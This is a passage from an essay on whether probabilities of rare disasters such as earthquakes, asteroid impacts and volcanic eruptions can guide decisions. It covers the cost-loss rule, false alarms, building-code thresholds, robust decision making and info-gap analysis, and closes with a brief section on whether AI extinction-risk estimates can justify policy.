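The choice of experimental concept also affects what a test can find. Marzocchi compared eleven models of Italian seismicity with the historical catalogue, which the modellers had already used to build them. For each model, he calculated a p-value, the probability of data at least as far from the prediction if the model is right. For Italy as a whole, no p-value was below 0.12, but for Calabria alone, one model had a p-value of 0.0009. A model can get the national total right while putting the earthquakes in the wrong places. For this reason, a later paper by Marzocchi and Jordan (2018), *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models*, recommends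 using several concepts. Seismologists have also tested forecasts made in advance, including ten years of next-day forecasts for California in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*.

### Tetlock's set of "unique" events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had often heard intelligent people say that an event was unique and so could not have a probability. His test of this claim needs no model. *Allegedly Unique Events*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his proposal to put all the events that these people call unique into one set and see whether anyone can forecast them. The set might include the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. If some people consistently forecast these events well, the events may not be so unique after all.

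Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster does better than chance. Suppose that 20 of 100 "unique" events happen. Someone who says "20 percent" every time gets a Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster gives 60 percent to 20 of the events, and 12 of those happen, then gives 10 percent to the other 80, and 8 of those happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score, 0.12, because they can partly tell which events will happen. They would also need to repeat this on new questions, since in a large crowd somebody will do well by luck. Tetlock says that the best forecasters in his studies were fairly well calibrated and stayed good over time.

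A frequentist can accept all of this by treating "60 percent" as the share of events that happen when this forecaster says 60 percent. That is close to Kossobokov's demand for a long series of tests of the forecasting method. It is still a large concession, because the argument from uniqueness requires the event itself to repeat. If a series of different events can support a probability, being unique does not disqualify an event from having one. But the forecaster's record supports a new probability only as far as the new question resembles the old ones, and a question about a great earthquake within thirty years may not resemble them much.

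The blog post also asks whether anyone really believes that nuclear war was no more probable during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just after it, when Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is meaningless to talk about the probability of a unique event, but it does not show that the probability had a numerical value. Keynes could have agreed that the risk fell and still denied that anyone could put a number on it before or after.

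### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, and early observations allowed for a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. That flyby will happen once. On 27 January 2025, the estimated probability of impact passed 1 percent, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) and Sky at Night Magazine reported how the estimate then changed:

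| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| Late January | 1.2 percent |
| 7 February | 2.3 percent |
| 18 February | 3.1 percent |
| 19 February | 1.5 percent |
| 20 February | 0.28 percent |
| 23 February | 0.005 percent |

The 3.1 percent impact probability for 2024 YR4 was the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size. Universe Today's *As Expected, the Threat from 2024 YR4 has Essentially Dropped to Zero* put the peak at 2.8 percent, but the difference had no practical effect.

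The probability rose and then collapsed because of how astronomers calculate it. Telescopes measure the asteroid's position with small errors, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) simulated such orbits up to 2032 and found that 410 of them, or 4.1 ± 0.2 percent, hit the Moon. The margin is about the chance variation in a count of 410, so it does not include doubt about the physics.

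The asteroid's possible positions in 2032 formed a long, thin band because astronomers knew the plane of its orbit well but not how far along the orbit it would be. Earth took up a fixed length of this band. As new observations shortened the band, Earth's share of it grew, and so did the probability of impact. When the band became too short to include Earth, the probability fell sharply. WDRB reproduced NASA's explanation that the range of possible locations had moved farther from Earth.

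The Moon remained within the band. The probability of a lunar impact was 1.7 percent in late February 2025 and about 4 percent after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid that May. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to reproduce the 4 percent figure. Along one axis of the plane in which astronomers plot the flyby, the predicted position was 269,000 km from Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A lunar impact required a value between 257,870 and 260,500 km. About 4.2 percent of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation falls in that range.

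Webb found the asteroid again in February 2026, when it reflected about as much light as an almond at the distance of the Moon, according to NASA. The new position changed the prediction to 280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km, which put the lunar stretch about 28 standard deviations away. De Wit and colleagues report that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and that their data rule out any impact on Earth in the next 100 years.

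The asteroid was always going to miss Earth and the Moon. On the propensity interpretation, the chance of an Earth impact was therefore about zero even on 18 February 2025, so the 3.1 percent must have measured the uncertainty that remained after the observations up to that day. The estimate was not a mistake. A 3.1 percent probability implies that the threat will probably go away with more data, and a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told The Washington Times that he had expected it to. If astronomers followed 1,000 such asteroids, the impact probability should fall to zero for about 969 of them and rise to 100 percent for about 31.

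Few people disputed the number, apparently because it was based on the law of gravity and the typical errors of telescopes, which astronomers know from many other observations. They could also check this forecast before 2032, and in February 2026 the asteroid was only half a standard deviation from the position calculated from the earlier orbit. Seismologists have neither advantage, because they cannot measure the strain on a fault nearly as well as astronomers can measure a position, and they have no equation for when the fault will break.

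The asteroid is a problem for Stark too. He allows probability where data contain random measurement errors, as they do here. But he says it is backwards to treat the true value as random around the estimate, because the true value is fixed and only the estimate varies. The simulated orbits treat the true orbit as random in this way. If Stark's rule is strict, the 3.1 percent was not a probability either, which seems hard to accept.

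### Objections to degrees of belief

Le Cam, whom Stark quotes in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, compared personal probability to a shopkeeper who weighs goods by holding them and judging which feels heavier. The resulting weights could be perfectly consistent, but two heaps of 5,000 peas might turn out quite different even if the peas feel alike in pairs, and no one thinks shops should work this way. Stark adds that people judge weight poorly even with the object in their hands. Whole disciplines can also be biased. Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low, and later estimates took about 60 years to rise the remaining 0.8 percent because physicists did not stray far from the figures they already had. A panel of earthquake experts could also stay too close to existing estimates.

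This is a good objection to treating an opinion as a measurement before anyone has checked it. Le Cam went further and said that an impartial observer could not check such opinions at all, whereas a scale can check the shopkeeper's guesses. He is right about a single forecast, but an observer can check a hundred forecasts together, as Tetlock's test does. If a shopkeeper's guesses had matched the scale a thousand times, they would be worth trusting on a day when the scale broke. The objection remains strong for experts who issue one thirty-year forecast every few years, since they have almost no record. For such cases, North advises publishing the evidence and reasoning, submitting them to peer review and including the full range of responsible expert views. This helps readers see how the experts reached the number, but not how accurate such numbers usually are.

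Le Cam also asked for the probability that a certain very distant digit of π is a 7. Most people would say one in ten. But logic determines the digit, so a perfectly coherent person would have to say 0 or 1. Coherence is an ideal that nobody fully meets, so it is more useful for finding contradictions among a forecaster's numbers than as a pass-or-fail test.

Freedman's objection, which Stark repeats, is that nobody has to accept every bet. Anna can keep her money by sending the bookmaker away. One reply is that officials can't avoid betting, since a city that leaves its schools unreinforced is staking something on there being no earthquake. De Finetti gave another reply that doesn't depend on bets. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.70 to an earthquake and 0.40 to no earthquake, which add up to 1.10 instead of 1. The Brier scores for the two statements, where lower is better, total 0.25 if the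 earthquake comes and 0.85 if it does not. Forecasts of 0.65 and 0.35 would total 0.245 and 0.845, which is better in both cases. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that is certain to score better.

These replies work against people who state inconsistent numbers, but not against people who decline to state an exact one. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone who will buy the earthquake ticket at 50 cents or less, sell it at 80 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. So the betting argument does not require an exact probability such as 0.70, and a range may be more honest when the evidence is thin.

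Coherent beliefs can also be badly wrong. A forecaster who in 2000 gave a large Bay Area earthquake a probability of 0.001 and no such earthquake 0.999 was coherent, as was anyone who was 90 percent sure in February 2025 that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. The usual reply is that evidence brings coherent people's probabilities closer together, as it did with the open-minded person and the sceptic. But this happens only if they agree on which cases are exchangeable, did not rule out the truth at the start, and see enough cases. Stark adds that even then, in complicated models, the data may not overwhelm the starting opinion.

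Astronomers met these conditions within weeks. Bay Area seismologists have not agreed on which cases are exchangeable, and they have very few cases. Coherence gives their 0.70 a meaning, as a fair betting price consistent with their other prices. But another forecaster's 0.35 can be just as coherent, and only evidence about the faults can show which is more accurate.

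## The case for letting the number decide

On the betting view, buying protection against a disaster is much like buying a ticket that pays out if the disaster happens. Suppose a city can spend 2 million dollars on an evacuation that would prevent a loss of 100 million if the disaster came. If the chance of disaster is 3 percent, the evacuation prevents an expected loss of 3 million, so it is worth the 2 million. People who want probabilities to guide action would say that a mayor who accepts all three figures and still does nothing should explain what the calculation leaves out.

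### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used the general rule since at least the 1960s. ICEF (2011), the international commission on earthquake forecasting that the Italian government set up after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, derived it by comparing two options. Protection costs *C* whether or not the disaster happens. Doing nothing costs *L* if the disaster happens and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of *P* it costs *P* × *L* on average. Protection is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *P* × *L*, which means when

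*P* > *C* / *L*

The action threshold is the ratio *C*/*L*, which is 2 percent for a cost of 2 and a loss of 100. If the probability is 1 percent, doing nothing loses 1 on average, so spending 2 is a waste. If it is 5 percent, doing nothing loses 5 on average, so spending 2 saves a net 3.

*L* includes only losses that protection would prevent. An evacuation saves people but not their houses, so the houses don't count. The rule also ignores the time between the spending and the disaster, which is reasonable for an evacuation but not for a building meant to last fifty years.

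Each protective measure has its own threshold. If putting the emergency services on alert costs 0.01 and would prevent a loss of 5, its threshold is 0.2 percent. ICEF says the probability of a large earthquake usually stays below 1 percent a day, even when recent tremors have raised it more than a hundredfold. With these invented figures, a probability in that range could justify the alert but not the evacuation. Seismologists later used the same comparison to assess whether evacuating L'Aquila would have been worth the cost.

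A long-run average can be taken over different decisions, so it doesn't require the same disaster to recur. A national government that faces many separate threats can expect to spend less in the long run if it follows the rule for all of them. A mayor who makes one such decision in a lifetime can't rely on that average and has to rely on the comparison with a ticket. The mayor may also reasonably act when the probability is below the threshold if the loss would ruin the town, since losing 100 can be more than fifty times as bad as losing 2.

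### False alarms

Suppose officials receive 1,000 well-calibrated forecasts of a 3 percent chance of disaster, and each time protection costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100. If they always protect, they spend 2,000. If they never protect, about 30 disasters cost them about 3,000. Following the rule and protecting every time saves about a third of the money, although about 970 of the 1,000 protective acts are unnecessary.

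If every warning came at exactly the 2 percent threshold, 98 percent of them would be false. The real share is lower because some forecasts are well above the threshold. If half of the warnings came at 3 percent and half at 15 percent, 91 percent would be false.

Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth 10 dollars when they run to help, and a wolf would take three sheep worth 200 dollars each. The threshold is therefore 60/600, or 10 percent. If the boy followed the rule, up to 90 percent of his alarms could be false, but in the fable the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

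Officials can include lost trust in the calculation. If each false alarm does *F* worth of damage to their credibility, protection is worthwhile when *P* is greater than (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*). With *F* at 3, the threshold rises from 2 percent to 4.9 percent. But officials also lose credibility when a disaster comes without a warning, and including that damage would lower the threshold again.

Roulston and Smith also modelled a public that stops heeding warnings. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing it, so a 60 percent threshold produces 60 percent compliance and a 2 percent threshold produces 2 percent. If protection is cheap and forecasters issue every probability equally often, the best threshold is about 58 percent. The UK's severe weather service used 60 percent for its early warnings, and imperfect compliance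 might justify a threshold that high.

This doesn't carry over well to rare disasters, because forecasts seldom give them high probabilities. When Roulston and Smith allowed for that and assumed a public with little patience for false alarms, raising the threshold to about 60 percent cut average costs by less than 5 percent. Such a public acts only on near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come, so no threshold recovers much of the forecasts' value. Roulston and Smith concede that nobody understands well how false alarms affect compliance.

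Publishing the probability may make people more willing to follow the advice. In *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), the statistician Adrian Raftery reports an experiment in which people followed advice based on the rule only if they also saw the probabilities behind it.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Officials usually have little quantitative help when deciding whether to evacuate the area around a restless volcano. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2007) describes the decision as a subjective judgment by a few people, and proposes combining eruption probabilities with cost-benefit analysis instead. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting. State of Knowledge and Guidelines for Utilization* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which presents the Italian commission's findings, recommends standard alert procedures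 with probability thresholds based on costs and benefits.

Supporters want officials to set these thresholds before a crisis, partly to save time. If a cabinet waits until the ground is shaking to debate the value of a life, the volcano may erupt before it decides. A published threshold also means that two towns with the same probability and the same costs get the same treatment, and it gives people a fairer way to judge officials afterwards. Most justified alarms are false, so a false alarm is poor evidence of a mistake, but anyone can check whether the forecast had crossed the threshold. Some aid agencies already release payments when a flood forecast reaches a set level.

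A fixed threshold also allows the division of labour that the Italian commission recommended. Scientists estimate the hazard, and officials, who answer to the public, decide how much risk justifies how much disruption. If scientists also decide when to warn, their own interests can affect the warning. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* calculated the best warnings for a forecaster and for a typical user from the same forecasts. Red warnings were best for the user at the three highest of eight forecast levels, but the forecaster, who stood to lose more from false alarms, did best never to issue one. Raftery notes that officials may also be tempted to push responsibility for the decision onto the forecaster, which he thinks is harder when the forecast is a probability.

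Officials can still disagree about where the threshold belongs. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculated thresholds for evacuating people from Auckland, which stands on a volcanic field:

| Value placed on a life | One-month evacuation | Three-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.28 percent | 0.83 percent |
| NZ$1.8 million | 0.68 percent | 2.05 percent |

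A 1 percent probability would justify evacuation in three of these four cases. Volcanologists can't settle which row is right, so there is good reason to debate it in a year when the volcano is quiet.

### A threshold in building codes

The best-known threshold of this kind is in building codes. The US model code of 2000, which states and cities could adopt into law, used maps of the ground shaking that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. An engineer finds the site on the map and bases the design on the shaking shown there. The shaking varies from place to place, but its probability is the same almost everywhere.

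To turn this probability into a return period, suppose that strong shaking arrives at random at a constant rate, once every *R* years on average. The chance of none in 50 years is then e^(−50/*R*). Setting this equal to 0.98 gives *R* = 50 / −ln(0.98), or about 2,475 years. Dividing 50 by 0.02 gives 2,500, which is slightly too long because it ignores the chance of strong shaking occurring twice in the same 50 years. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* corrects for this by multiplying 0.02 by 1.01 before dividing. Canada adopted the same standard in 2005, and Earthquakes Canada's *Seismic Hazard Calculations* expresses it as a yearly probability of 0.000404.

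In 2012, the US code moved closer to the loss people care about by aiming its maps at a 1 percent chance that a building will collapse in 50 years. Engineers calculate that chance by combining the probability of each level of shaking with the probability that the building would collapse under it. Across most of the country, the mapped shaking still has a return period of 2,000 to 3,000 years.

Near very active faults, the code caps the shaking at a level based on the typical large earthquake on the nearby fault, instead of relying on probability alone. One reason for the caps was to avoid drastic changes to existing requirements in coastal California. Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017) calculated their effect in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*. Between 11 and 12 million people live where the caps apply. The theoretical chance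 of collapse there is mostly 2 to 3 percent in 50 years, but it reaches 9.5 percent in places. Along parts of the San Andreas Fault, the return period of the capped shaking is as short as 181 years.

Luco and colleagues suggest allowing a higher chance of collapse in such places, up to about 3 percent, but stating it openly. San Jose's mapped shaking for low buildings would then rise from 1.5 to 1.9 times the force of gravity. Their proposal seems better than the cap because it lets people see how much extra risk they have accepted.

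### What the rule needs

The rule needs a calibrated probability, since otherwise the average loss it compares with *C* is wrong. A long record of forecasts lets users work around poor calibration. If events forecast at 20 percent happen 2 percent of the time, a user whose threshold is 2 percent can act when the forecast is 20 percent. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method for finding the best threshold for any weather forecasting system, whatever its quality. Great disasters are too rare for anyone to do this. At any one site, earthquake shaking with a 2,475-year return period has only a 1.2 percent chance of occurring in 30 years.

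A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the forecast and the true probability. With a cost of 2 and a loss of 100 as before, the threshold is 2 percent. If the forecast is 30 percent and the true figure is 3 percent, the error does no harm because both are above the threshold. If the forecast is 0.5 percent and the true figure is 5 percent, officials do nothing and lose 5 on average when they could have spent 2. With those two figures reversed, they spend 2 to avoid an average loss of 0.5.

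The worst tenfold underestimate is a forecast just below 2 percent when the true probability is almost 20 percent, which wastes about 18. The worst tenfold overestimate is a forecast just above 2 percent when the true probability is just above 0.2 percent, which wastes about 1.8. Officials therefore have a reason to act when a forecast near the threshold is doubtful and they have no idea which way it errs.

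The rule also needs known costs and losses on a single scale, which can be the harder requirement. Raftery reviewed five forecasting projects and concluded that formal decision theory has an important role, but only in a limited range of applications. It works best when people know and agree on their losses, usually measured in money. His clearest example is a wind-energy company that bids to supply power and pays a set penalty if it falls short.

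The International Whaling Commission had to set a quota for Inuit hunters that would let the bowhead whale population recover. Raftery and his colleagues calculated a probability distribution for the number of whales that hunters could take without shrinking the population. The commission's scientists doubted that people would agree on how to weigh the harm of killing a whale against the benefit to an Inuit community, so they did not try to calculate *C*/*L*. They recommended the 5th percentile as an upper limit, which kept the risk of a decline to 5 percent, and the commission set the quota slightly below it. Over the next ten years the whale population grew substantially and the hunt continued.

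The 2-percent-in-50-years standard is also a limit on risk, since a true cost-loss threshold would vary with the cost of strengthening each building and the value of what was inside. Decisions made under such limits still depend on a probability, but the trade-off between cost and loss is left unstated. Raftery's statistics department did much the same when it used probabilities to decide how many funded places to offer graduate students. The chair made 23 offers, above the break-even number of 20, without writing down a loss function. In hindsight, the choice implied that losing a teaching post was twice as bad as having to find outside funding for a student.

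Raftery acknowledges that the theory may apply more widely than this suggests. People often can't list all their losses, but they may be able to say roughly how many times worse one kind of error is than the other, and for many decisions that ratio is enough.

### Model output as a probability

Leonard Smith of the London School of Economics, Roulston's co-author on the shepherd boy paper, has a more basic objection. In *Probabilistic prediction without probabilities* (2012), he argues, much as Stark and Freedman did about the Bay Area forecast, that a probability calculated from a model describes the model's runs, not events in the world. If a flood appears in ten of a thousand simulations, 1 percent is the share of simulations with a flood. It is also the probability of a real flood only if the model is good enough.

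*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes how experts adjusted climate model results in the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The range from the models should have had a 90 percent chance of containing the global temperature at the end of the century, but the panel's experts gave it only about a two-thirds chance. If the remaining third is split evenly between the two ends, the probability of a temperature above the range is about 17 percent, compared with 5 percent from the models alone. Someone who acts when the probability exceeds 10 percent would act on the experts' figure but not on the models'.

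Supporters of the rule can answer that the experts' correction is itself a probability, so officials should use the corrected figure. Smith similarly proposes publishing an estimate of the chance of a "big surprise" that the model can't produce. Suppose a model gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, but experts think there is a 5 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case they would put the chance of disaster at 30 percent. The total is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30, or 2.45 percent, which is above the 2 percent threshold. But more than half of that total comes from the experts' two untested guesses, so for rare disasters the decision can easily depend on the least reliable part of the estimate.

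Smith's objection is weaker for what he and Thompson call "weather-like" tasks, in which forecasters can compare many predictions with outcomes. It is much stronger for "climate-like" tasks, in which the outcome comes too late to help with the decision. A thirty-year earthquake forecast is closer to the climate case. Smith argues in *Never expect the expectation* (2018) that advisers should sometimes set aside even the best available forecast.

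He and Thompson worked with the START Network, a group of aid organisations that takes 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For a 2018 heatwave in Pakistan, they judged that forecasters could be reasonably confident several days ahead, early enough for the network to act. When a forecast contains little information, they advise the network to set it aside and decide on social, economic and practical grounds.

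## The case for preparing instead of deciding by the number

An aid network that sets a weak forecast aside still has to decide how to spend its money. Some people who distrust disaster probabilities would spend it on preparation, meaning standing measures taken before any specific warning, such as building codes, stockpiles, disease surveillance and drills. They are much warier of triggered decisions, meaning costly acts such as evacuations or closures that officials take because a forecast has crossed a set level.

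They argue that a poorly grounded probability, one with neither a long record of similar cases nor a well-tested model behind it, can justify preparation but not a costly action triggered by the forecast. A modest precaution kept in place all the time may be worthwhile at every probability that informed people find credible, so it hardly matters which probability is right. An evacuation is usually worthwhile only above a particular probability, and we can't tell from a poorly grounded estimate whether the true probability is that high.

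### Sources of the claim

No single writer makes exactly this case, but Stark and Freedman came close in *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?*, where they advised people to prepare without relying on the published figure. They did not doubt that a large earthquake would come, and the forecasters agreed that people should prepare. In its 1999 fact sheet, USGS compared the Loma Prieta earthquake with the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, which had the same magnitude, 6.9, and killed more than 6,000 people and caused $100 billion in damage. Loma Prieta could have done similar harm if it had struck beneath a city. That is a good reason to strengthen buildings whether the thirty-year probability is 0.35 or 0.70. But USGS also thought that acting on the odds themselves would save lives.

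In 2022, Stark proposed a way to prepare for earthquakes without forecasting their probability. He suggested that engineers might do better to start from a financial budget and ask how they would spend, say, $10 million on hardening a structure. If they start from a risk budget and ask how to give the structure a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 years, they need probabilities for the shaking it will meet in that time. He thinks people are better at ranking risks than at quantifying them, and better at engineering calculations than at seismological ones.

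Engineers can sometimes choose between repairs without knowing the chance of strong shaking. Suppose the money would pay either to brace a building's ground floor, which cuts the chance of collapse in strong shaking from 30 to 10 percent, or to replace its heavy roof, which cuts it from 30 to 25 percent. Bracing lowers the overall chance of collapse four times as much, whatever the chance of strong shaking, because that chance multiplies both reductions. This shortcut fails if the repairs help in different earthquakes. If bracing matters in severe shaking and the roof in moderate shaking, the engineers need to know how much more often moderate shaking happens.

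Stark also objects to the cost-loss rule because it puts every cost and benefit on one scale. In his example, a sandwich is worth the sum of a score for its filling and a score for its condiment. Someone who prefers peanut butter and jelly to turkey and cranberry sauce, and turkey and mustard to ham and jelly, must then prefer peanut butter and mustard to ham and cranberry sauce, because the turkey and jelly scores cancel when the two preferences are added. Stark says he has the first two preferences but not the third, so no such scores describe his tastes, and he doubts that human lives, endangered species and money fit on one scale any better. A fixed budget avoids only part of this problem, since the people spending it still have to compare a saved life with a saved monument.

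He adds that many people would take a guaranteed $1 million over a 10 percent chance of $20 million, although the gamble pays twice as much on average. He says other considerations may matter more than the average when the gamble is taken only once.

The management researchers Goodwin and Wright reached a similar position in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*. They reviewed eight methods, including statistical models, expert judgment, prediction markets and scenario planning, and concluded that all have weaknesses for rare, high-impact events. One of their examples is a scenario workshop at a large European mortgage bank, held months before the American sub-prime collapse. The directors showed no awareness of anything that could lead to it, and the bank was considering more sub-prime lending.

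Goodwin and Wright recommend that organisations protect themselves with redundancy, flexibility and diversity. A company, for example, would favour projects that it can expand or shrink later, that bring in different technology or customers, and that it can insure. But they don't object to probabilities in general. If a county had a reliable probability of an earthquake in the next ten years, they would use it, however small, to set spending.

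In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King revive Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argue that in many important decisions nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. They prefer finding plans that hold up under unforeseen events to calculating the best response to made-up probabilities.

### One range of estimates, two prices

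Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 200 that protection could prevent, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere from 1 to 3 percent. One protective measure costs 1 a year and another costs 4.

| Yearly probability | Average loss avoided | Net gain at a cost of 1 | Net gain at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 percent | 4 | +3 | 0 |
| 3 percent | 6 | +5 | +2 |

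Under the cost-loss rule, the cheap measure is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 1/200, or 0.5 percent. Experts who disagree about the probability can all support it, since it would still break even if the true probability were half the lowest estimate. The more expensive measure has a threshold of 4/200, or 2 percent, which is in the middle of the range of estimates. An expert who estimates 1 percent should oppose it, and one who estimates 3 percent should support it. The average of those two estimates is exactly 2 percent, so it doesn't favor either choice.

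The cheap measure is a robust option, one that does acceptably well across the whole range of credible probabilities. Choosing it still requires confidence that the probability is at least 0.5 percent, but that is much easier to show than whether the probability is 1 percent or 3 percent.

The same reasoning can avoid the reference class problem. Different stretches of the Bay Area's earthquake record gave probabilities of 35, 70 and 91 percent over thirty years, or about 1.4, 3.9 and 7.7 percent a year. A measure with a threshold of 1 percent a year is worthwhile at all three, so a mayor considering it does not have to choose a reference class, but would have to if the threshold were 3 percent. The same approach applies to Japan's two very different figures for a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough.

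### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve more than one uncertain quantity. Deep uncertainty is a state in which experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities of the outcomes. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for it called robust decision making. Analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the option that suits it best. Here they start with the options and look for conditions that would make each one fail. The work has five steps:

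1. The people involved agree on their goals, list the options and the uncertain quantities, and choose a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option succeeds from those in which it fails.
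4. They show what people would gain and lose by choosing one option over another under those conditions.
5. They change the options to repair the weaknesses, then test them again.

The loss in the example above might also be uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 300. The cheap measure at least breaks even in every combination of loss and probability. The more expensive one always fails to break even if the loss is below 133 or the probability is below 1.3 percent. Otherwise, the result depends on both. People can then discuss whether they believe those conditions hold.

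They should be more careful with the share of futures in which an option succeeds. The more expensive measure pays for itself in about 44 percent of evenly spaced combinations, but this is only a count of model runs. If analysts also included probabilities between 0 and 1 percent, the share would fall to 29 percent, even though nothing about the disaster would have changed.

An early application compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together and neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Analysts kept 1,611 futures that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. For each future, they calculated every policy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy for that future. The combination of tax and subsidy had low regret over a wide range of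 futures and the smallest worst-case regret.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the method to several climate-economy models at once, without assigning each a probability. It reports how policies perform in different futures, which an average would hide, and finds that searching for robust policies favours faster emissions cuts. According to *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), the method's strength is that it needs no input probabilities, and its weakness is the work required to explore so many futures.

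Analysts still need a rule for comparing options across futures, and some rules bring a probability back in. The max-min rule picks the option with the best worst case, which in effect means using the highest probability estimate. In the example with a loss of 200, the highest estimate of 3 percent gives an average cost of 6 a year without protection, so the rule favours paying 4. If one more expert estimated 10 percent, the rule would justify spending up to 20 a year. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) judges that this rule is often too conservative, and *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that planning for the worst case can be very costly and still fail when something unforeseen happens.

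The min-max regret rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Call the cost *C*, the loss *L*, and the lowest and highest probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. People who pay for protection regret it most if the probability was *p*₁, by *C* − *p*₁*L*. People who don't pay regret it most if it was *p*₂, by *p*₂*L* − *C*. The first regret is smaller when

*C* / *L* < (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

This is the cost-loss rule with the midpoint of the range as the probability. With a cost of 4, both regrets are 2, so the two options tie. For simple choices like this one, analysts who give a range instead of a probability still, in effect, choose a probability when they set the ends of the range.

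### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion, an Israeli university, developed another method, info-gap theory, from earlier work on the reliability of mechanical structures. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide well. The central question, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, is how wrong the data and models can be before an option stops giving an adequate result.

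The analyst starts with a best estimate and decides what result would be good enough. In the example with a loss of 200, the best estimate might be 2 percent a year, and a measure might be good enough if it pays for itself. The analyst then lowers the probability until the measure fails. If the measure costs *C* a year and the estimate is *p*, the largest shortfall it can tolerate, as a fraction of the estimate, is

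1 − *C* / (*pL*)

This margin is 0.75 for the measure that costs 1, so the true probability could be 75 percent below the estimate without making the measure a bad buy. The margin is 0.25 for the measure that costs 3 and zero for the one that costs 4, because any overestimate would make that one a bad buy.

Ben-Haim (2017), in *Info-Gap Theory*, also applies the method to the time a community needs to recover after an earthquake, where a new technique may look better than a familiar one but be less well understood. Suppose the familiar technique for restoring a town's water should take 20 days, with a typical error of 5 days, and the new one should take 15 days, with a typical error of 15. If the town can manage without water for 30 days, the familiar technique can tolerate twice its typical error and the new one only its typical error. If the town can manage for only 18 days, the familiar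 technique fails even if the estimate is exactly right, while the new one has a small margin. The two are equally robust if the town can manage for 22.5 days. So the town has to decide how long it can manage without water before it can tell which technique is safer.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap analysis for years on a website that calls it "voodoo decision making". His main objection, in *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty*, is that when uncertainty is severe, the starting estimate is a wild guess, so the results are too. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he adds that the analysis is local, because it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate, and that it is really the max-min rule under another name.

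The example supports him. If the best estimate had been 8 percent instead of 2, the measure that costs 4 would also have a tolerance of 0.75, and nothing in the calculation would show which estimate was better. A tolerance of 0.75 doesn't mean that a 75 percent error is unlikely, either. Info-gap analysis is still a good way to show officials how much an option depends on an estimate they have some reason to trust. Where they have no such estimate, testing options across the whole credible range, as in robust decision making, is safer.

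### Justifying the cost to those who bear it

Another argument for the claim is political. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which is about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. A government that restricts people's freedom or makes them pay owes them a justification, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, which people can ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The need for justification is greatest when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls more on some people than on others. Companies and other private decision makers are free to use the forecasts.

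Their evidence includes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 0.38 percent. If a government would impose a costly restriction only when the risk was above 1 percent, it would act on the first figure but not the second, and it would have to explain why it chose one over the other.

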